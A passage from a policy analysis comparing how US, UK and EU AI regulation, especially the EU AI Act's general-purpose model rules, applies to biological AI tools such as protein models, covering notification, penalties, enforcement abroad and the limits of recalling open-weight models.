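This gap does not matter for most small models, which pose little danger, but nobody was required to check whether any small model was dangerous.

### The general model

The provider of the general language model has the fullest set of duties, and only in the EU. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start, and a notification may be due before training ends. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it must supply the evidence and cannot rely on its safeguards. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

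For a large protein model such as ESM3, the Commission would instead have to make the case for designation, and the provider could present new evidence and ask for a reassessment after six months. The same biological ability can therefore get much more scrutiny in a language model than in a protein model.

Scrutiny is uneven even for language models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report that Halstead co-wrote, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks and what they tell the AI Office. Their results are hard to compare because they use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. They have also concentrated on the standard public version of each model and paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes for selected users. This is a significant omission,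 because professional biologists are obvious candidates for such programmes. The report recommends that providers use a standard format to report how much a model helps with biological tasks, and that they decide in advance how they will respond if a model reaches a given capability level.

In the US, developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP had no federal reporting duty even in 2024, and California's newer law does not cover those models either. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 did not create a standing duty for other developers.

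### Enforcement on five points

The next table compares the US order at the end of 2024 with British guidance and with the EU's rules for general-purpose models in December 2026.

| | US order | UK guidance and institute | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory surveys under a defence law | Voluntary | Binding regulation |
| Who can demand information | Commerce Department | Nobody | European Commission, through the AI Office |
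| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| How officials would notice a breach | Mainly from what developers report or publish | There is no duty to breach | Notifications, complaints, whistleblowers and evaluations |
| Who can undo it | The next president, by order | Ministers, at any time | The Parliament and the Council, by legislation |

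#### Information

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three stages in the Commission's powers over providers. The AI Office can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with help from independent experts and access to the source code. It can then request changes. The strongest measures in the European Commission's *Article 93* are restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it. Before requesting changes, the office can negotiate with the provider, and the Commission can make binding any promises the provider offers to reduce systemic risk.

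The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. By November the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This is more than the UK institute can require of anyone, but a developer who reasonably believes that a protein model is outside the Act would have little reason to expect such a request.

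#### Penalties

The US order set no penalty of its own, but the Commerce Department's surveys relied on the Defense Production Act, which makes wilful refusal to comply a crime. The maximum fine of $10,000 is trivial for a company that can afford to train a large model, though the threat of prosecution may not be.

EU fines are much larger. Christoph calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for withholding information or refusing access to a model as for any other breach. Christoph gives a lower maximum for those two breaches, 1% or €7.5 million. *Article 101* also requires fines to be proportionate, so a small biology company would be unlikely to face the full €15 million for a minor failure.

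#### Noticing a breach

All three systems depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose. The Commerce Department had to know which companies to survey. Outsiders could check a model against the threshold only if its developer had published enough to estimate the compute. Developers have done this for only a small share of biological models.

EU officials have more ways to learn of problems with AI models. Providers must report serious incidents, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and whistleblowers can report confidentially through an AI Office tool. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

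That may not be enough. Uuk describes an open letter from members of the European Parliament, researchers and three civil society groups. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Pour Demain, one of the three groups, had earlier recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, according to Christoph.

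Extra staff would help most with large companies. A whistleblower tool is useful when hundreds of employees know about a model, but in a university laboratory, the only people who know that a team skipped an assessment may be its own members.

#### Undoing the rules

The US order lasted less than 15 months before a new president revoked it. British ministers can change their guidance even more easily. They renamed the AI Safety Institute and shifted its emphasis to security without a new law.

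The AI Act is harder to undo, though legislators can still amend it fairly quickly. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, entered into force about eight months later. Among other changes, it narrowed the definition of "safety component" to stop the high-risk category from extending too far, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

The Commission can change some important details without such legislation. It can adjust the compute threshold for systemic risk through delegated acts, and it can amend or withdraw its guidelines by itself. For biological tools, the guidelines matter most, because a new edition could bring large protein models under the Act, or later remove them, without a vote in the Parliament.

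### Developers abroad

The US and the EU would have treated xTrimoPGLM-100B differently if it had been a language model. US reporting rules depended on who developed a model and where, so they did not cover a Chinese model even if scientists in the US used it.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies to providers who place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. In the Commission's view, a developer can do this by uploading the model to a public repository or offering it through an online service, free or paid. The developer, not the repository, is then the provider. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, unless their model is open-source and without systemic risk. If xTrimoPGLM's developers offered it in the EU, its Chinese origin would not exempt them from the Act's duties, though the guidelines' language criterion probably would.

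A foreign developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from a model's distribution and use. If another company then puts the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. This works reasonably well for chatbots, which usually reach people through a product, but less well for protein models. A European laboratory might download a protein model despite the exclusion and use it only for its own research, and the AI Office might then have no provider to pursue.

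Enforcement abroad is also hard. A fine has little effect on a developer with no business or assets in Europe. The Commission can threaten to cut off access to the EU market, which OpenAI or DeepSeek would take seriously, but a foreign university that gives its model away has no sales to lose. The UK does not face this problem because it has no duties to enforce.

### After the weights are public

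The power to recall a model is most useful while its provider still controls it. If the Commission recalled the small version of ESM3, the provider could remove the official download and public repositories would probably remove their copies, but the copies on users' own computers would still work.

Withdrawing an open model would not remove the models that other scientists had already built from it. For example, Epoch's 2026 database includes 58 fine-tuned versions of ESM-2, Meta's family of open protein models.

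EU rules place few duties on the people who make such modifications, because fine-tuning rarely reaches the threshold of a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, or three times the training compute of the largest ESM3. A team could therefore give an open language model as much biological training as ESM3 received without taking on a provider's duties. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could make an exception if the change in risk was significant. The Commission's reasoning also implies that the original provider should anticipate smaller modifications, but a provider would have difficulty foreseeing everything biologists might do with an open model.

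The largest ESM3 model runs on a server, so its provider can still change its filters, exclude a customer or switch the model off. These controls can fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some people had got around its biological safeguards, including restrictions on users in certain regions. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not say they intended harm. But Anthropic could discover the problem because they were using its own service, while the developer of an open model would usually not know if users got around its safeguards.

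The US threshold therefore covered the version of ESM3 that its provider can still restrict, but not the small version, which nobody can restrict now that it has been published. Qureshi and colleagues note, however, that all three sizes have the same core functions. A duty to assess the small version or limit its release could have made a difference only before publication.

Even a rule that applied before publication might do little to restrict the cheapest tools. If a model costs $170 to train, another competent group could reproduce it from the paper and the data. Developers have released the training data for about 46% of the models in Epoch's database, and the weights for half as many. For small models, restricting access to a few especially sensitive datasets may therefore be more effective than restricting weights, although it would also hinder legitimate research.

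After a model is published, a government can still fine its developer for breaking a rule, which may make later developers more careful. DNA screening and vaccines may reduce the harm from a dangerous model, but the model remains available.

### Was the EU strictest, and did the US do least?

The EU is the strictest of the three on general-purpose models as of December 2026, but it is misleading to describe it that way for biological tools in 2024. The AI Act had by far the largest fines, but its duties for general-purpose models had not begun and probably did not cover biological tools. Of the five biological tools compared, only the largest ESM3 probably came with a duty at the end of 2024, and the US imposed it. Two years later, the EU probably still requires nothing of the five tools' developers. New guidelines could change this for the larger models, but not for the university model.

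In 2024 the US was the only one of the three with a rule that named biological models, so it did not do the least that year. The rule was weak and may never have produced a report on a biological tool, but the UK placed no legal duty on developers of these tools and had only an institute that relied on their cooperation. Since January 2025 neither country has required developers of biological tools to report them, assess their risks or limit their release. The US does have stricter rules for federally funded scientists who order DNA or do dangerous laboratory work.
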